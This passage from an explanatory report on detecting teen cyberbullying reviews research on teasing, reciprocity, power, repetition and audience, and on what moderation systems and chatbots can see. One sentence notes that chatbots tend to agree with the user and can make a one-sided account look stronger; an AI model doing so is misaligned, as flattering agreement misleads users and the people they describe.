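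The study is better evidence that something happens than of how often it happens. Its 27 participants were all at university in one Canadian province, so it left out young people who did not go to university, including any whose schooling suffered because of bullying. Each student had to supply one clearly harmful and one clearly playful episode, which probably excluded many of the ambiguous cases that a moderator would find hardest. The accounts also depend on memory, and a student may now resent a joke that seemed funny at the time. But hindsight has one advantage, which is that a 20-year-old has little reason to keep pretending that a joke was funny at 14.

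### Why targets laugh along and joke back

Teenagers still at school describe the same pretence. In *‘It’s not really that funny’*, Phoenix, Craddock and colleagues (2026) interviewed 130 ethnic minority pupils aged 13 to 18 in London and Bristol about colourism, which is prejudice against people with darker skin or with features further from those associated with whiteness. Of these, 89% described colourist jokes at their current or previous schools.

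Many pupils said the jokes did no harm and nobody took offence. Others said targets sometimes laughed because they felt they had to. A 14-year-old boy said targets always laughed but he knew "for a fact" they felt hurt. A girl of the same age, whom the researchers call Imani, once told her classmates that a joke wasn't really funny, and they replied that she was only saying so because she was Black. She said she giggled with the rest during a later round of jokes about someone's skin because she couldn't really say anything.

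Another boy, John, said that a target may find a joke funny at first and feel victimised afterwards. If he is right, even a sincere laugh does not reliably show how the target will feel later.

The pupils also gave different reasons for trading these jokes. Ibraheem thought that friends didn't mind being compared to monkeys, because the other person would probably say it back and both knew it wasn't serious. John said that a pupil with dark skin would make such a joke about another dark-skinned pupil to get in first. Friendly and nervous exchanges would look much the same in a chat log.

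A target may also joke back to keep the peace. In *Responding to Interpersonal Teasing* (2007), teasers felt friendlier towards a target who replied with warm humour than towards one who ignored them or made an aggressive joke. That gives a hurt teenager a practical reason to sound amused, especially if they will see the teaser again the next day.

Phoenix and colleagues studied an unusually loaded kind of joke, mostly told face to face, and call for research on how it works online. Teenagers may find it easier to laugh sincerely at a joke about something like a haircut. The interviews can't show what proportion of laughing targets are hurt, but they do show that the concealment Andrews and Dawes heard about is not just a product of hindsight.

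### Is teasing between friends safe?

Research on aggression among friends gives good reason to doubt that teasing between friends is always safe. A developer who wanted to avoid false alarms might assume it is, because friends tease each other.

Felmlee and Faris (2016), in *Toxic Ties*, mapped friendship, dating and online aggression among 788 pupils in grades 8 to 12 at one New York school. Penn State's *Youth Cyberbullying Among Current or Former Friends and Dating Partners* reports that the survey took place in 2011 and that the incidents ranged from threats and embarrassing photos to identity theft. About 17% of pupils reported some involvement in the past week. The rate of aggression was 4.3 times higher between friends than between friends of friends. In the study's statistical model, friendship made the odds of victimization more than six times higher (quoted in VICE's *Teen Sweethearts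 and BFFs Are Terrorizing Each Other Online, Study Reveals*).

Those effects are large, but they come from a single school. Friends also presumably message each other far more than other pupils do, which gives them more opportunities to be cruel online.

*With Friends Like These* (Faris, Felmlee and McMillan, 2020), a larger study that also covered offline aggression, analysed surveys of 5,526 pupils in grades 8 to 10 at 14 schools in North Carolina. In autumn 2004 and spring 2005, pupils could name up to five close friends, up to five schoolmates who had picked on them or been mean to them in the past three months, and up to five they had treated that way. The researchers told them to disregard friendly teasing, so the results are less likely to simply reflect banter, although each pupil still had to decide what counted as friendly.

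Of the pairs who were friends in the autumn, 1.8% had an aggressive relationship in the spring, compared with 0.6% of friends of friends and 0.1% of more distant schoolmates. Some of this gap arises because friends tend to share a school year, gender or ethnic background, and aggression is more common between similar pupils. After the researchers controlled for these similarities and for aggression in the autumn, the odds of aggression were still 3.13 times as high between friends as between pupils who were not friends.

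Friendships that lasted the whole school year were no safer than those that ended. It also made little difference whether both pupils had named each other as friends or only one had. Child Trends had suggested that some bullies wrongly believe they are joking with a friend. Such one-sided friendships may exist, but in North Carolina mutual friendships had a raised risk too.

Faris and colleagues checked whether friends were crueller because they spent more time together. They could test this only among friends. Pupils who had visited each other's homes or gone out together in the past week were no more likely to be aggressive than those who had not. But the odds of mistreating a friend were 1.66 times as high for pupils who felt only "somewhat close" to that friend as for those who felt "very close". The researchers also blame competition for status, since friends often want the same place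 in the same group.

Cruelty from friends was associated with worse mental health. For each friend who had mistreated them, pupils scored 0.20 points higher for depression on a scale from 0 to 4, compared with 0.08 points for each distant schoolmate. The difference between these figures was not statistically significant, although the researchers had predicted that cruelty from friends would be more distressing.

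Over 98% of the friends were not cruel to each other, and friends accounted for only 14% of all aggressive pairs, so these findings don't show that friendship is dangerous in general. The surveys also come from one region and are two decades old, from before group chats became part of school life.

The findings are compatible with the common impression that most rude remarks between friends are jokes. In the North Carolina data, about 18 in every 1,000 pairs of friends were aggressive, compared with about 1 in every 1,000 pairs of distant schoolmates. Suppose, for illustration, that another 500 of the friend pairs and another 2 of the distant pairs tease each other playfully. If a system flagged every pair that exchanged rude remarks, 18 of the 518 friend pairs would be aggressive, or about 3%, compared with 1 of the 3 distant pairs.

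Friendship is therefore a fair reason to be less suspicious of one rude message, but not to stop checking, because a system that ignored messages between friends would miss all 18 aggressive pairs. It would also ignore most of what it was meant to moderate, since many members of a group chat are likely to be friends or friends of friends.

### Counting who teases whom

If friendship is too crude a guide, a system could look at whether the teasing goes both ways. A simple measure of balance, invented here for illustration, divides the smaller number of teases by the larger. A score of 1 means the counts are equal, and 0 means all the teasing goes one way. If Sam has teased Leo 12 times this term and Leo has teased Sam 14 times, the score is 12 ÷ 14, or 0.86. If Sam had teased Leo only once, the score would be 1 ÷ 14, or 0.07.

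Some evidence suggests that it matters whether teasing is mutual or one-sided. In *Just banter?*, Burnett Heyes (2019) asked 162 English pupils aged 11 to 17 which classmates they teased, pranked or created drama with, and whether this was mutual or one-sided. The pupils then chose an imaginary hot sauce for each classmate to drink, from mild and enjoyable to painful and damaging. They chose hotter sauces where they reported one-sided teasing, whether they were the teaser or the target. The result held after Burnett Heyes accounted for the strength of the relationship.

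Mutual teasing had no such link overall, but the link grew with age, and older pupils gave hotter sauces to classmates with whom they traded teases. Their mutual teasing may have been more hostile, or giving a friend an absurdly hot sauce may itself have been a joke. Nobody drank any sauce, and the study relied on one pupil's opinion of whether the teasing was mutual. Burnett Heyes suggests checking whether the classmate agreed.

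A score of 0.86 does not prove that the teasing is friendly. Sam's 12 teases might be about Leo's spelling while Leo's 14 are about a scar that Sam hates, or Sam might be joking back only to look unbothered. The two might also be enemies. In the North Carolina schools, pupils were far more likely to be aggressive towards someone if that person had been aggressive to them, so a lot of real hostility would also produce a high score. The score also ignores timing. If Leo made all his jokes in September, and Sam lost patience and sent 12 insults in October, the score would be the same as if they had joked back and forth.

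A score of 0.07 may be worrying, but it could also have an innocent explanation. Sam might tease Leo about his shoes every day at lunch and leave the teasing in the chat to Leo. Sam might also be a shy friend who enjoys the jokes but doesn't want to make any. Or Leo might have sent 13 of his 14 messages on the day of the haircut, when everyone, including Sam, was laughing about it.

The score is also unreliable when there are only a few teases. Suppose Sam and Leo are equally inclined to tease, so who makes each new tease is like a coin toss. After four teases, there is a 62.5% chance of a 3 to 1 or 4 to 0 split, which gives a score of 0.33 or less. After 15 teases, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 1 would happen by chance only about once in 1,000 times, so a score of 0.07 would reflect a real imbalance in the chat, though not necessarily in the friendship. The coin toss is a simplification,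 because real teases are often replies to earlier ones, but it shows that a system should not judge balance from a handful of messages.

A system also has to find the teases before it can count them. The National Institute of Justice, a US government research agency, describes a study of US pupils in grades 6 to 8 in which each participant produced about 2,000 electronic messages in a semester. If a classifier recognised Leo's blunt jokes but missed Sam's dry ones, it would make a balanced friendship look one-sided.

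The measure's biggest weakness is that it counts teases but leaves out whether either person could stop them, which is the more important half of reciprocity. Gabriel, a 14-year-old in the study by Phoenix and colleagues, said that when his friends told him a joke was a bit too much and asked him to stop, "we still keep on doing it lightly". His group might score close to 1 even though the teasing continues after someone asks for it to stop.

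### Twitter's use of interaction history

Twitter, now called X, used a related signal on a large scale. In 2020 it began testing prompts that asked people to reconsider a reply that looked harmful or offensive before sending it. Twitter acknowledged in *Tweeting with consideration* (2021) that the early system sometimes prompted people unnecessarily because it often failed to distinguish offensive language from sarcasm and friendly banter.

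In response, Twitter made the system consider the relationship between the two people, including how often they interacted, which in effect gave regular contacts more benefit of the doubt than strangers. According to The Week's *Twitter will ask users to 'reconsider' mean replies they 'might regret later'*, Twitter reasoned that people who regularly answer each other are more likely to know what tone suits them both.

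That was a sensible change for a public network, where a stranger and a friend may use the same words as an insult. Mistakes also did little harm, because people who saw a prompt could still send the reply unchanged. But the signal measures mutual contact, which is weaker evidence than mutual teasing. A teenager who keeps answering a tormentor, whether to argue or to seem good-humoured, also interacts with that person often. Another reason for caution is that friends in the North Carolina study who spent more time together were not clearly kinder, though the study measured visits and outings, and online replies might work differently.

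Interaction history would also be less useful in Sam's group chat. Four friends who message one another every day would all count as close contacts, so the signal could hardly separate a kind joke from a cruel one. Adgully's *Twitter Launches Updated Promts for Offensive Comment Alerts* shows that the benefits Twitter announced came from its earlier tests, so we can't tell from them whether considering the relationship between users reduced either false alarms or misses.

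### What Sam's "lol" may conceal

Sam's "lol" could mean that Sam was amused or wanted to end the subject. Sam may also have laughed at first and felt worse by bedtime. Or Sam may have objected to a joke last month, heard from the others that some people can't take a joke, and typed "lol" ever since.

What Sam does next is often more informative. The table shows invented numbers for 100 teenagers who receive a joke like Leo's, of whom 80 are amused and 20 are hurt. One teenager can appear in several rows.

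| What the target does | Amused teenagers (of 80) | Hurt teenagers (of 20) | Share of this group who are hurt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Types "lol" | 60 | 12 | 17% |
| Says nothing more that evening | 20 | 10 | 33% |
| Leaves the chat | 2 | 3 | 60% |
| Asks Leo to stop | 1 | 4 | 80% |

Before anyone reacts, the chance that a given teenager is hurt is 20%. A "lol" lowers it only to 17%, because amused and hurt teenagers both type it. The real percentages could be quite different, but there is good reason to expect the reactions to rank in the same order. Typing "lol" is easy and protects the target from further attention. Leaving the chat means losing touch with the group, and asking Leo to stop risks more mockery, so few people would do either without a reason.

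Silence is the weakest of the later signs, because Sam may be eating dinner or doing homework. Silence is more informative when it breaks a habit, for example if Sam usually sends 30 messages an evening and sends none for three days after the joke, but the cause would still be uncertain.

Leaving the chat is stronger evidence that something is wrong, particularly if Sam leaves within minutes of a joke. But it doesn't identify the problem. Sam may have quarrelled with someone else, or a parent may have taken the phone away and deleted the app.

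A request to stop is the most informative reaction because it states what Sam wants and lets Leo know. It can still be ambiguous. The girl at the lunch table told her friends to stop while smiling, and Gabriel's friends apparently put up with more of the same. But if Leo takes a playful "stop" seriously, the group loses one joke, whereas if he ignores a serious one, he keeps hurting someone who has asked him to stop.

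The absence of a request to stop is much less informative, because 16 of the 20 hurt teenagers in the table never make one. Daashan, a 13-year-old whom Phoenix and colleagues interviewed, said it can feel intimidating to object when many people are joking about one person.

Mickail, a 17-year-old in the same study, did object. His friends had nicknamed him "slave", and at first he took it as a joke. When he realised they had chosen the name because of his skin, he got them together and told them how he felt. Some took it well, and he moved away from the ones who didn't. A boy with no other friends to turn to might have kept laughing along instead of objecting.

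## Power imbalance, repetition and audience

Mickail was able to move away from the friends who took his objection badly. A power imbalance can make it hard for a target to do that, or to answer back at all.

So far, Leo has made one joke about Sam's haircut. Most adults would worry more about the same lawnmower joke if it were his eleventh about the haircut this month, if he made it in a bigger class chat and three classmates joined in, or if somebody copied the chat to the whole year group.

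### Where power comes from

Size and strength are the easiest advantages to see. *How do we identify potential perpetrators of indirect bullying*, a 2026 review, notes that higher status among peers can be harder to recognise. The definition in *What is Bullying?*, from the Ontario school board HWCDSB, lists many sources of power, including age, intelligence, economic status, religion, ethnic origin, sexual orientation and disability. INEE's *Bullying*, a glossary entry from an international education network, adds access to embarrassing information.

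These advantages work in different ways. A stronger pupil can make the target afraid of a shove in the corridor. When four people mock one, every answer the target gives may bring four more jokes. A popular pupil can expect others to laugh, and anyone who defends the target risks annoying someone whose approval they want. Embarrassing material can give power to a teenager who has no other advantage. A quiet girl who keeps a screenshot of her friend's confession may never need to mention it, because the friend knows she has it.

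Power also depends on the setting. Sam may be the best footballer in the year and have more power at practice, while Leo, who set up the group chat and can remove people from it, has more power online.

Researchers find power hard to measure even when they can ask questions. *Do adolescents exposed to peer aggression at school consider themselves to be victims of bullying?*, a study of pupils aged 11 to 15, did not require a power imbalance in its measure of bullying and notes that other researchers have struggled to capture it in assessments of children. The usual solution is to ask the target, and *Measuring 8 to 12 year old children's self-report of power imbalance* describes a questionnaire for this. The target's answer is a perception, but the CDC's definition accepts a perceived imbalance. Perception also affects behavior, since a target who believes they can't answer back probably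 won't try.

### When a joke counts as repeated

Repetition usually means that the same person or group targets someone more than once. Eleven haircut jokes from Leo are clearly repeated teasing, whether or not they are bullying. Other patterns are less clear. *Literature Review and Content Analysis of Bullying Assessments* describes repetition as occurring "across time or victims", so a pupil who mocked eleven classmates once each would be repeating the behaviour. If eleven classmates each made one joke about Sam's hair, Sam would have heard eleven jokes even though no classmate had repeated the behaviour.

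Under many definitions, a single act can count as bullying. The CDC's definition includes aggression that is highly likely to happen again, and according to the 2026 review, most researchers also accept a single act that severely harms the victim. Kaufman et al. (2020) cite a definition that includes intensity as well as frequency.

UNESCO (2024) links repetition to the target's fear that a one-off event might happen again. That fear can be as real after one incident as after several, and counting incidents in a message log does not measure it.

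The idea of repetition is hardest to apply to a single online post. In an invented continuation of the example, Priya, another member of Sam's chat, copies Leo's joke to a year group of 180 pupils. Of these, 150 read it, 12 forward it, and someone posts it again after half-term. Leo and Priya have each acted once, but after Leo's original post the joke has been shared 14 times and read at least 150 times, and Sam may be reminded of it whenever someone makes a lawnmower noise in the corridor.

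If only Leo's acts count, nobody has done anything repeatedly, although Sam may feel hounded. If every reading counts, almost any public insult becomes repeated as soon as two people see it, and repetition no longer helps distinguish bullying from teasing. It makes more sense to count shares, because everyone who forwards the joke chooses to do something new. This also avoids blaming Leo for publicity he didn't choose. But not every share is an act of aggression, since a pupil might forward the joke to ask a friend how to help Sam.

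### Whether the criteria mark out worse harm

Ybarra, Espelage and Mitchell (2014), in *Differentiating youth who are bullied from other victims of peer-aggression*, tested whether power imbalance and repetition identify the young people whom bullying affects most. They analysed an online survey of 3,777 Americans aged 13 to 18. Sixty percent said someone about their age had bullied or harassed them in the past year.

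Those young people then said whether the other person had more power or strength, for instance because they were bigger or more popular, and whether it had happened "again and again". They also reported how often it happened and how much it affected them.

| What the young person reported | Number | School work affected | Friendships affected | Very or extremely upset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither greater power nor repetition | 860 | 6% | 11% | 21% |
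| Greater power only | 320 | 10% | 16% | 36% |
| Repeated, but less than monthly | 72 | 14% | 27% | 48% |
| Monthly or more often | 392 | 26% | 31% | 31% |
| Greater power, and repeated less than monthly | 102 | 40% | 46% | 60% |
| Greater power, and monthly or more often | 547 | 50% | 53% | 65% |

A more powerful aggressor alone was associated with a rise of 4 percentage points in affected school work, and frequent bullying alone with a rise of 20. If these increases simply added up, about 30% of young people who reported both would have had trouble with school work, but 50% did. Some of the excess may reflect differences in frequency within the "monthly or more often" category, which includes daily bullying. Among young people with a more powerful aggressor, 35% reported bullying at least weekly, compared with 13% of the others.

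The survey can't show that power made the bullying more harmful, because a teenager who feels badly hurt may see the aggressor as more powerful as a result. Ybarra and colleagues also caution that the sample came from one online panel, and only 7% of those invited responded.

A US government survey found the same pattern in the 2014–15 school year. NCES's *Among students ages 12 through 18 who reported being bullied at school* reports that school work suffered for 33% of these students when both power imbalance and repetition were present, 15% when only one was present and about 4% when neither was, though the last estimate is imprecise. In *Frequency, Power Differential, and Intentionality and the Relationship to Anxiety, Depression, and Self-Esteem*, Malecki, Demaray and colleagues (2014) surveyed 612 pupils in grades 7 and 8 at one suburban school. Power and intent helped to explain differences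 in anxiety, depression and self-esteem even after the researchers controlled for frequency. A system that only counts hostile messages would therefore miss relevant information.

The criteria work better for ranking cases than for deciding which ones deserve attention. The table's percentages and group sizes suggest that roughly half of the very upset young people (about 450 of 870) reported only one of the two features or neither. In a separate survey of 1,150 young people that Ybarra and colleagues analysed, 30% had experienced online aggression without cyberbullying, while 16% had experienced both.

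*Let's prevent peer victimization* supports this objection with two examples, an attack with a bat and a sexual assault. Either could happen only once, or between equals, and so fall outside the technical definition of bullying, but schools that adopt bullying programmes want to stop such acts too.

*A behaviorally specific, empirical alternative to bullying* tests a new measure on 1,949 Americans aged 10 to 17. The measure is based on aggravating features such as injury, a weapon, sexual content, prejudice or several perpetrators. It identified twice as many young people with serious episodes as the conventional measure, which is based on power imbalance and repetition. The comparison somewhat favours the new measure, because the features that made an episode serious were largely the ones it was designed to find. The result still shows that a system could miss many serious episodes if it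 waits for repetition.

### What young people mean by "bullying"

When pupils define bullying themselves, they rarely mention the criteria researchers use. Researchers in Ontario asked pupils aged 8 to 18 to complete the sentence "A bully is…" and analysed 854 answers. Some 92% mentioned negative behaviour, but only 26% mentioned a power imbalance, 6% repetition and 1.7% intent. Older pupils mentioned power more often, in about a third of answers from grade 7 upwards.

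Pupils can leave something out of a definition without rejecting it. A child who writes that a bully "picks on" people may assume that the victims are weaker and that it happens often. Also, the question was about a bully, which invites a description of a person, and about half of the pupils described the bully's personality.

By contrast, The Conversation's *The difference between bullying and everyday life* describes group discussions in which pupils, parents and teachers all said that a power imbalance was central to bullying. One pupil explained that in a fight both sides take part, whereas in bullying "you can't fight back because I'm bigger than you". Comparing bullying with fighting probably makes people think about power in a way that completing a sentence does not.

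The wording of a question also affects how much bullying pupils report. The Ontario researchers gave another group of pupils a standard definition before asking how often others had bullied them in the past week. Those pupils reported slightly less bullying (an average of 0.43 on a scale from 0 to 4) than the ones who had written their own definitions (0.54).

If a teenager tells a chatbot that a peer is bullying him, he may mean one joke or many. The word shows that something is wrong, but the chatbot would still have to ask whether the behavior was repeated and whether the peer has more power than he does. Developers face the same difficulty if they ask teenagers to label messages as bullying without defining the term.

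### How rank changes a tease

Power can also change what people say. In *Teasing in hierarchical and intimate relations* (1998), Keltner and colleagues examined teasing in a University of Wisconsin fraternity, an all-male student society. Keltner later described the study in a magazine essay, which Isegoria's *In Defense of Teasing* (2008) quotes at length.

The researchers divided the men into groups of four, each with two established members and two newcomers. They gave each man a random pair of initials and asked the other three to invent a nickname that fitted the initials and a story to explain it. One nickname for "A. D." was "another drunk".

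Established members teased the newcomers sharply. The newcomers also teased each other sharply, but gave established members nicknames that praised them. The most popular newcomers teased more playfully than the others and received more flattering nicknames.

Each man teased each of the others once, so a count would make every pair look balanced. The difference in rank appeared only in the tone. A system that compared tone instead of counting messages could detect that Leo mocks Sam while Sam replies with compliments. That pattern could reflect a difference in rank, or Sam could be kinder than Leo.

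Keltner reports that the men became better friends afterwards, and that teasers liked a target more when he showed signs of embarrassment, such as blushing or looking away. But Keltner also found that targets felt more negative emotion than teasers. The men were getting to know each other anyway, so their friendships might have grown without the teasing. A newcomer who hated his nickname also had good reason to hide his dislike from the men whose acceptance he wanted. Ranks weren't randomly assigned, so other differences between newcomers and established members could have contributed to the results.

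The ethnographer Marjorie Goodwin, who had studied girls on a playground, replied to the essay in *Candy Goodwin on Teasing* (2008). She agreed that friends can use ritual insults to complain playfully, but warned that it is often unclear whether an insult is ritual or personal.

High status does not always make teasing harsher. *Teasing, Taunting, and the Politics of Politeness* (Kraus, Oveis and colleagues, 2014) found that high-status adolescents tended to do what the situation called for. High-status boys provoked others more directly when the task was to taunt, and were warmer when the task was to cheer a partner on. A popular pupil may therefore follow the group's habits, whether gentle or cruel, so popularity is a poor predictor of harsh teasing without some knowledge of those habits.

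### Jokes about race and skin colour

A joke can draw on a power imbalance that exists outside the friendship. If Leo mocks Sam's haircut, Sam can mock Leo's shoes. But Sam has no equivalent reply if Leo mocks the colour of Sam's skin and nobody at the school has ever suffered for having skin like Leo's.

In *They were just making jokes* (2016), Sara Douglass and colleagues studied what they call ethnic or racial teasing, which is discrimination in the form of humour between friends and close peers. They began with ten interviews and two focus groups, in which adolescents consistently dismissed the teasing's negative messages as harmless because the remarks were supposed to be funny.

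The researchers then asked a different sample of 79 adolescents, with an average age of 15.7, to keep a diary for 21 days. When others teased them this way, participants who were already anxious felt more socially anxious that day, and the increase lasted into later days. The same joke might not affect a less anxious friend.

Oxford University Press (2024) reports that participants experienced an average of 3.49 incidents over the three weeks, and estimates that socially anxious adolescents had a little over two days of anxiety a week as a result. That figure appears to come from multiplying just over one incident a week by two days per incident. It is rough because it assumes that anxious participants experienced the average number of incidents and that the effects never overlapped.

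A diary records feelings soon after the event, so it is less prone to memory errors than the interviews with university students about their schooldays. But the diary study is still correlational, and a teenager who is having an anxious day may notice more jokes or take them more seriously. The study also covers only about 276 incidents, an average of 3.49 for each of its 79 participants.

Roles in racial/ethnic teasing were less fixed than in typical bullying. Fordham University, where Douglass did the research, reports that students were sometimes teasers and sometimes targets. Joining in did not make the jokes safe. According to Oxford University Press, adolescents who were not generally anxious felt more anxious when they directed ethnic humour at themselves. Douglass (2013), in *Capacity and perspective in racial/ethnic teasing*, also found that such teasing benefited relationships only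 when those involved had agency, meaning some control over what happened. Power therefore matters here too, because a target who can't change the subject or stop the joke has little agency.

Teasers and targets from the same ethnic group are not necessarily equals either. The pupils whom Phoenix and colleagues interviewed thought jokes about skin shade were more acceptable within a group, but darker-skinned pupils were still the usual targets. Black classmates with lighter skin nicknamed Mickail "slave". A system that treated shared ethnicity as a sign of safety would have missed this. It might also miss a common joke in the interviews, in which someone pretends not to see a dark-skinned pupil when the lights go out, because the joke can be made without insulting words.

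The size of each ethnic group in a school is not a reliable measure of its power. WCER's *School Context Shapes Peer Ethnic Discrimination* describes research by Bellmore, who found the most peer discrimination in moderately diverse schools and the least in the most diverse ones. Bellmore's explanation is that two groups of similar size may compete for status, while power is more evenly spread where there are many groups.

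### Jokes about bodies

Teasing about appearance can also do more damage than the teaser expects, and Kruger and colleagues found the widest gap between teasers' and targets' ratings on this subject. *Associations Between Specific Forms of Teasing and Body Image Dissatisfaction in Adolescents* (Pinto and Ribeiro, 2026) surveyed 1,032 pupils aged 14 to 19 at public high schools in Boa Vista, northern Brazil.

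The pupils reported whether they had been given disparaging looks, mocked for their appearance, mocked for poor coordination, or called names about their weight. They also chose two drawings from a set of nine bodies, ranging from very thin to very large: the one most like their own body and the one they would like to have. The two choices matched for 27.1% of pupils. Another 41.2% were dissatisfied because they felt too large, and 31.7% because they felt too thin.

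All four kinds of teasing were associated with both kinds of dissatisfaction. Mockery of appearance had the strongest associations, with relative risk ratios of 2.08 for feeling too large and 2.75 for feeling too thin. To illustrate the second ratio, suppose that among pupils who had not been mocked, as many felt too thin as were satisfied. Among otherwise similar pupils who had been mocked, 275 would feel too thin for every 100 who were satisfied.

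The other ratios ranged from 1.42 to 1.87. Their margins of error overlap with those for mockery of appearance, so the order is uncertain. The result for poor coordination is still useful, because a joke about how someone throws a ball doesn't mention looks or weight, so a filter for insults about bodies would probably miss it.

Pinto and Ribeiro allowed for pupils' measured weight and height, among other things, so the links don't simply reflect larger or thinner pupils being mocked more. But they collected all their data at one time, so they can't show which came first. Mockery may make pupils unhappy with their bodies, unhappy pupils may notice and remember more mockery, and classmates may pick on someone who already seems self-conscious.

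The analysis also grouped pupils who had been mocked once with those who were mocked all the time, and it did not measure power. It therefore can't show whether a joke hurts more when it is repeated or when it comes from a popular pupil. It does give a reason not to dismiss a joke about someone's body just because it falls short of bullying.

### When classmates join in or watch

If three classmates add their own jokes to Leo's, each of the four has teased Sam only once, but Sam has received four jokes in a few minutes. A system that checks each sender separately would find no repetition. The balance of power has also shifted against Sam, who is now outnumbered.

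Onlookers matter even when they write nothing. UNESCO describes bullying as happening within a network of people, often without an effective or caring response from peers or adults. Ybarra and colleagues suggest that an adult could help a target shift the balance of power, for example by finding a friend who will defend them. In the class chat, a classmate writing "leave it, it looks fine" might help Sam more than a clever reply from Sam would.

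Teenagers who object to a joke have reasons to keep quiet. Mulvey, Palmer and Abrams (2016), in *Race‐Based Humor and Peer Group Dynamics in Adolescence*, asked 256 mostly European American pupils in grades 8 and 10 about race-based jokes. The older pupils found the jokes more acceptable and were less likely to expect anyone to intervene. Those who rejected the jokes were more likely to expect intervention, but they also thought that a pupil who spoke up was more likely to be excluded from the group.

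The pupils were predicting what others would do, and real groups may behave differently. Their answers still suggest that silence is poor evidence of approval. Phoenix and colleagues interviewed a girl who described classmates beating their chests at a large, dark-skinned boy and calling him a gorilla. She found it dehumanising, but asked, "what can I do?"

Priya creates a different problem when she copies the chat to the year group. The three people who first saw Leo's joke knew him and Sam, and may have known that the two often tease each other. Most of the 180 people in the year group don't know that, so they see only an insult and Sam's "lol". Sam can ask Leo to stop, but can't realistically ask everyone who has a screenshot. Even if Leo deletes his message and apologises, he can't stop the copies from spreading.

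### What a system could measure

A system can't observe power, repetition or humiliation directly, but it can measure things that often go with them. The cases in the table are invented.

| Criterion | Possible measure | A case where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Numbers | How many people tease the target in the same conversation, and how many defend them | Five friends tease a boy on his birthday, and he loves it |
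| Popularity | Network position, such as how many classmates start conversations with each person | A popular girl's closest friends bully her |
| Age | The difference between the ages or school years on two accounts | A younger pupil gave a false age to open an account |
| Control of the chat | Who can add or remove members | The administrator is the target, and is afraid to remove anyone |
| Embarrassing material | Threats to post a photo or screenshot | The threat was made at school, and the chat contains only "remember what I've got" |
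| Repetition | Message history, including the number of jokes on one subject and the days on which they occur | Eleven jokes about a haircut are a running joke that the target started |
| Audience | Reshares, and the size of the groups that receive them | Pupils pass round a screenshot on an app that the system can't see |

Message history is probably the most useful of these measures, but a safeguard needs to consider the timing of messages as well as their number. Among the young people in Ybarra and colleagues' survey who reported both repetition and a more powerful aggressor, 21% said that the bullying happened less than monthly. Some may have been bullied intensely for a short time. Averaged by month over a school year, eleven jokes in one weekend would look like a minor problem.

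A student's position in the social network can be a more seriously misleading measure of power. In an invented case, Maya captains the netball team and gets messages from more classmates than anyone else in her year. Three close friends have a screenshot in which she admits to cheating in an exam. They joke about it every day in a private chat, and she laughs along because they could show it to a teacher, but once she replies angrily. A system that measured popularity across the year would rate Maya as powerful and might treat that reply as bullying. Comparing the four girls within their chat would work better because it would show that the friends keep raising the subject and Maya never does.

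## What AI systems can see and recognise in teenagers' messages

A system could detect that Maya's friends keep bringing up the screenshot only if it could read their private chat. Many systems can't, and a more accurate model wouldn't change that.

### What each system can see

A platform's moderation system, a school monitor and a chatbot would each receive information about a different part of what happened between Leo and Sam. The table shows what each would typically receive, although products vary.

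| Evidence | Platform | School monitor | Chatbot | What encryption or offline history hides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intent | Leo's exact words, and what he writes about Sam elsewhere on the service | Leo's words, if he uses a school account | What the user says about Leo, and any messages the user pastes in | The words themselves, if the chat is encrypted, and Leo's grin at lunch |
| Reciprocity | Who teases whom, if the service keeps the history | Teasing in school chats and documents | One person's account of who teases whom | Sam's daily jokes about Leo's shoes |
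| Power | Shared contacts, group size, and who can remove members | Year groups, and staff who know the pupils | Whatever the user mentions | Strength, popularity at school, or a screenshot on someone's phone |
| Repetition | The number and dates of messages on the service | The number and dates of messages on school accounts | The user's memory, and earlier conversations if the chatbot keeps them | Jokes in the corridor or on another app |
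| Target's reaction | "lol", silence, leaving the chat, or a report | The same signs on school accounts, and a counsellor who can ask | Sam's own answer, if Sam is the user | Sam's face, and the hat the next day |

End-to-end encryption scrambles a message so that only the devices of the people in the chat can read it. The company that runs the service may still know who wrote to whom and when, but it can't read the message. If someone in the chat reports a message, the app may send the company a readable copy, so a moderator may see only the chats in which somebody has already complained.

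A platform without this encryption usually has the fullest written record. A school monitor probably has much less, because teenagers have little reason to joke with friends on an account that staff can check. A chatbot starts with no record and gets only the user's side. Because chatbots tend to agree with the user, they can make that side look stronger than it is.

Researchers training or testing these systems also have trouble getting access to teenagers' messages. In *CyberAgressionAdo-v1*, Ollagnier, Cabrio and colleagues (2022) note that a lot of aggression between teenagers happens on private messaging apps, whose privacy policies prevent researchers from collecting the conversations. Most of the evidence on what models can recognise therefore comes from public posts or from bullying that people have acted out or made up.

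### One message or a whole conversation

A single-message classifier assigns each message to a category, such as bullying or not bullying. It can detect the insult, the exaggeration and the skull emoji in Leo's message. But it receives the same input whether this is Leo's first haircut joke or his eleventh, so it has no basis for treating them differently.

A conversation classifier also receives the earlier messages, along with who wrote each one and when. It may use facts about the accounts, such as age or shared contacts. It can count the jokes and check whether Sam ever makes one back. A large language model, the kind of model behind today's chatbots, can classify single messages or whole conversations, depending on how much of the chat the developer gives it. Reading more of the chat takes more computing power and exposes more of teenagers' private conversations.

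*Aggressive, Repetitive, Intentional, Visible, and Imbalanced* (Ziems, Vigfusson and Morstatter, 2020) uses a Twitter exchange to show why the rest of the conversation matters. One tweet, an obscene insult in capital letters, looks like an attack, but the thread above it shows two people swapping insults as a joke, with nobody else involved. The paper also cites a study of Instagram in which only 30% of the threads containing profanity were cyberbullying. The most negative posts in that study were often about politics, sport or matters between friends.

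In *Cyberbullying Governance on Social Media*, a survey of methods for detecting and responding to online abuse, Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) write that much research has judged posts one at a time. They argue that one remark can be enough to identify offensive language, but that cyberbullying develops over repeated interactions. It may begin with sarcasm or exclusion, before anyone writes an open insult.

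A high score for classifying single posts can be misleading. In *Promoting security and trust on social networks*, García-Méndez and de Arriba-Pérez (2024) used a language model to answer seven yes-or-no questions about each post, including whether it was sarcastic, humiliating or threatening. A simpler model then combined the answers with features such as word count and emotional tone to classify the post. The system scored close to 90% on every measure.

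That is a good result for finding abusive posts, and the seven answers help to explain each decision. But none of the questions covers what happened before the post or how the target took it. The score doesn't show whether the system could tell Leo's friendly joke from the same joke in a campaign against Sam.

### Labelling the criteria one by one

Ziems and colleagues appear to have made the first direct attempt to label the criteria for bullying separately. They found that each earlier dataset's definition used only some of five criteria: aggressive language, repetition, harmful intent, visibility among peers and power imbalance. This made scores from different studies hard to compare, because a model could score well simply because the study used an easier definition.

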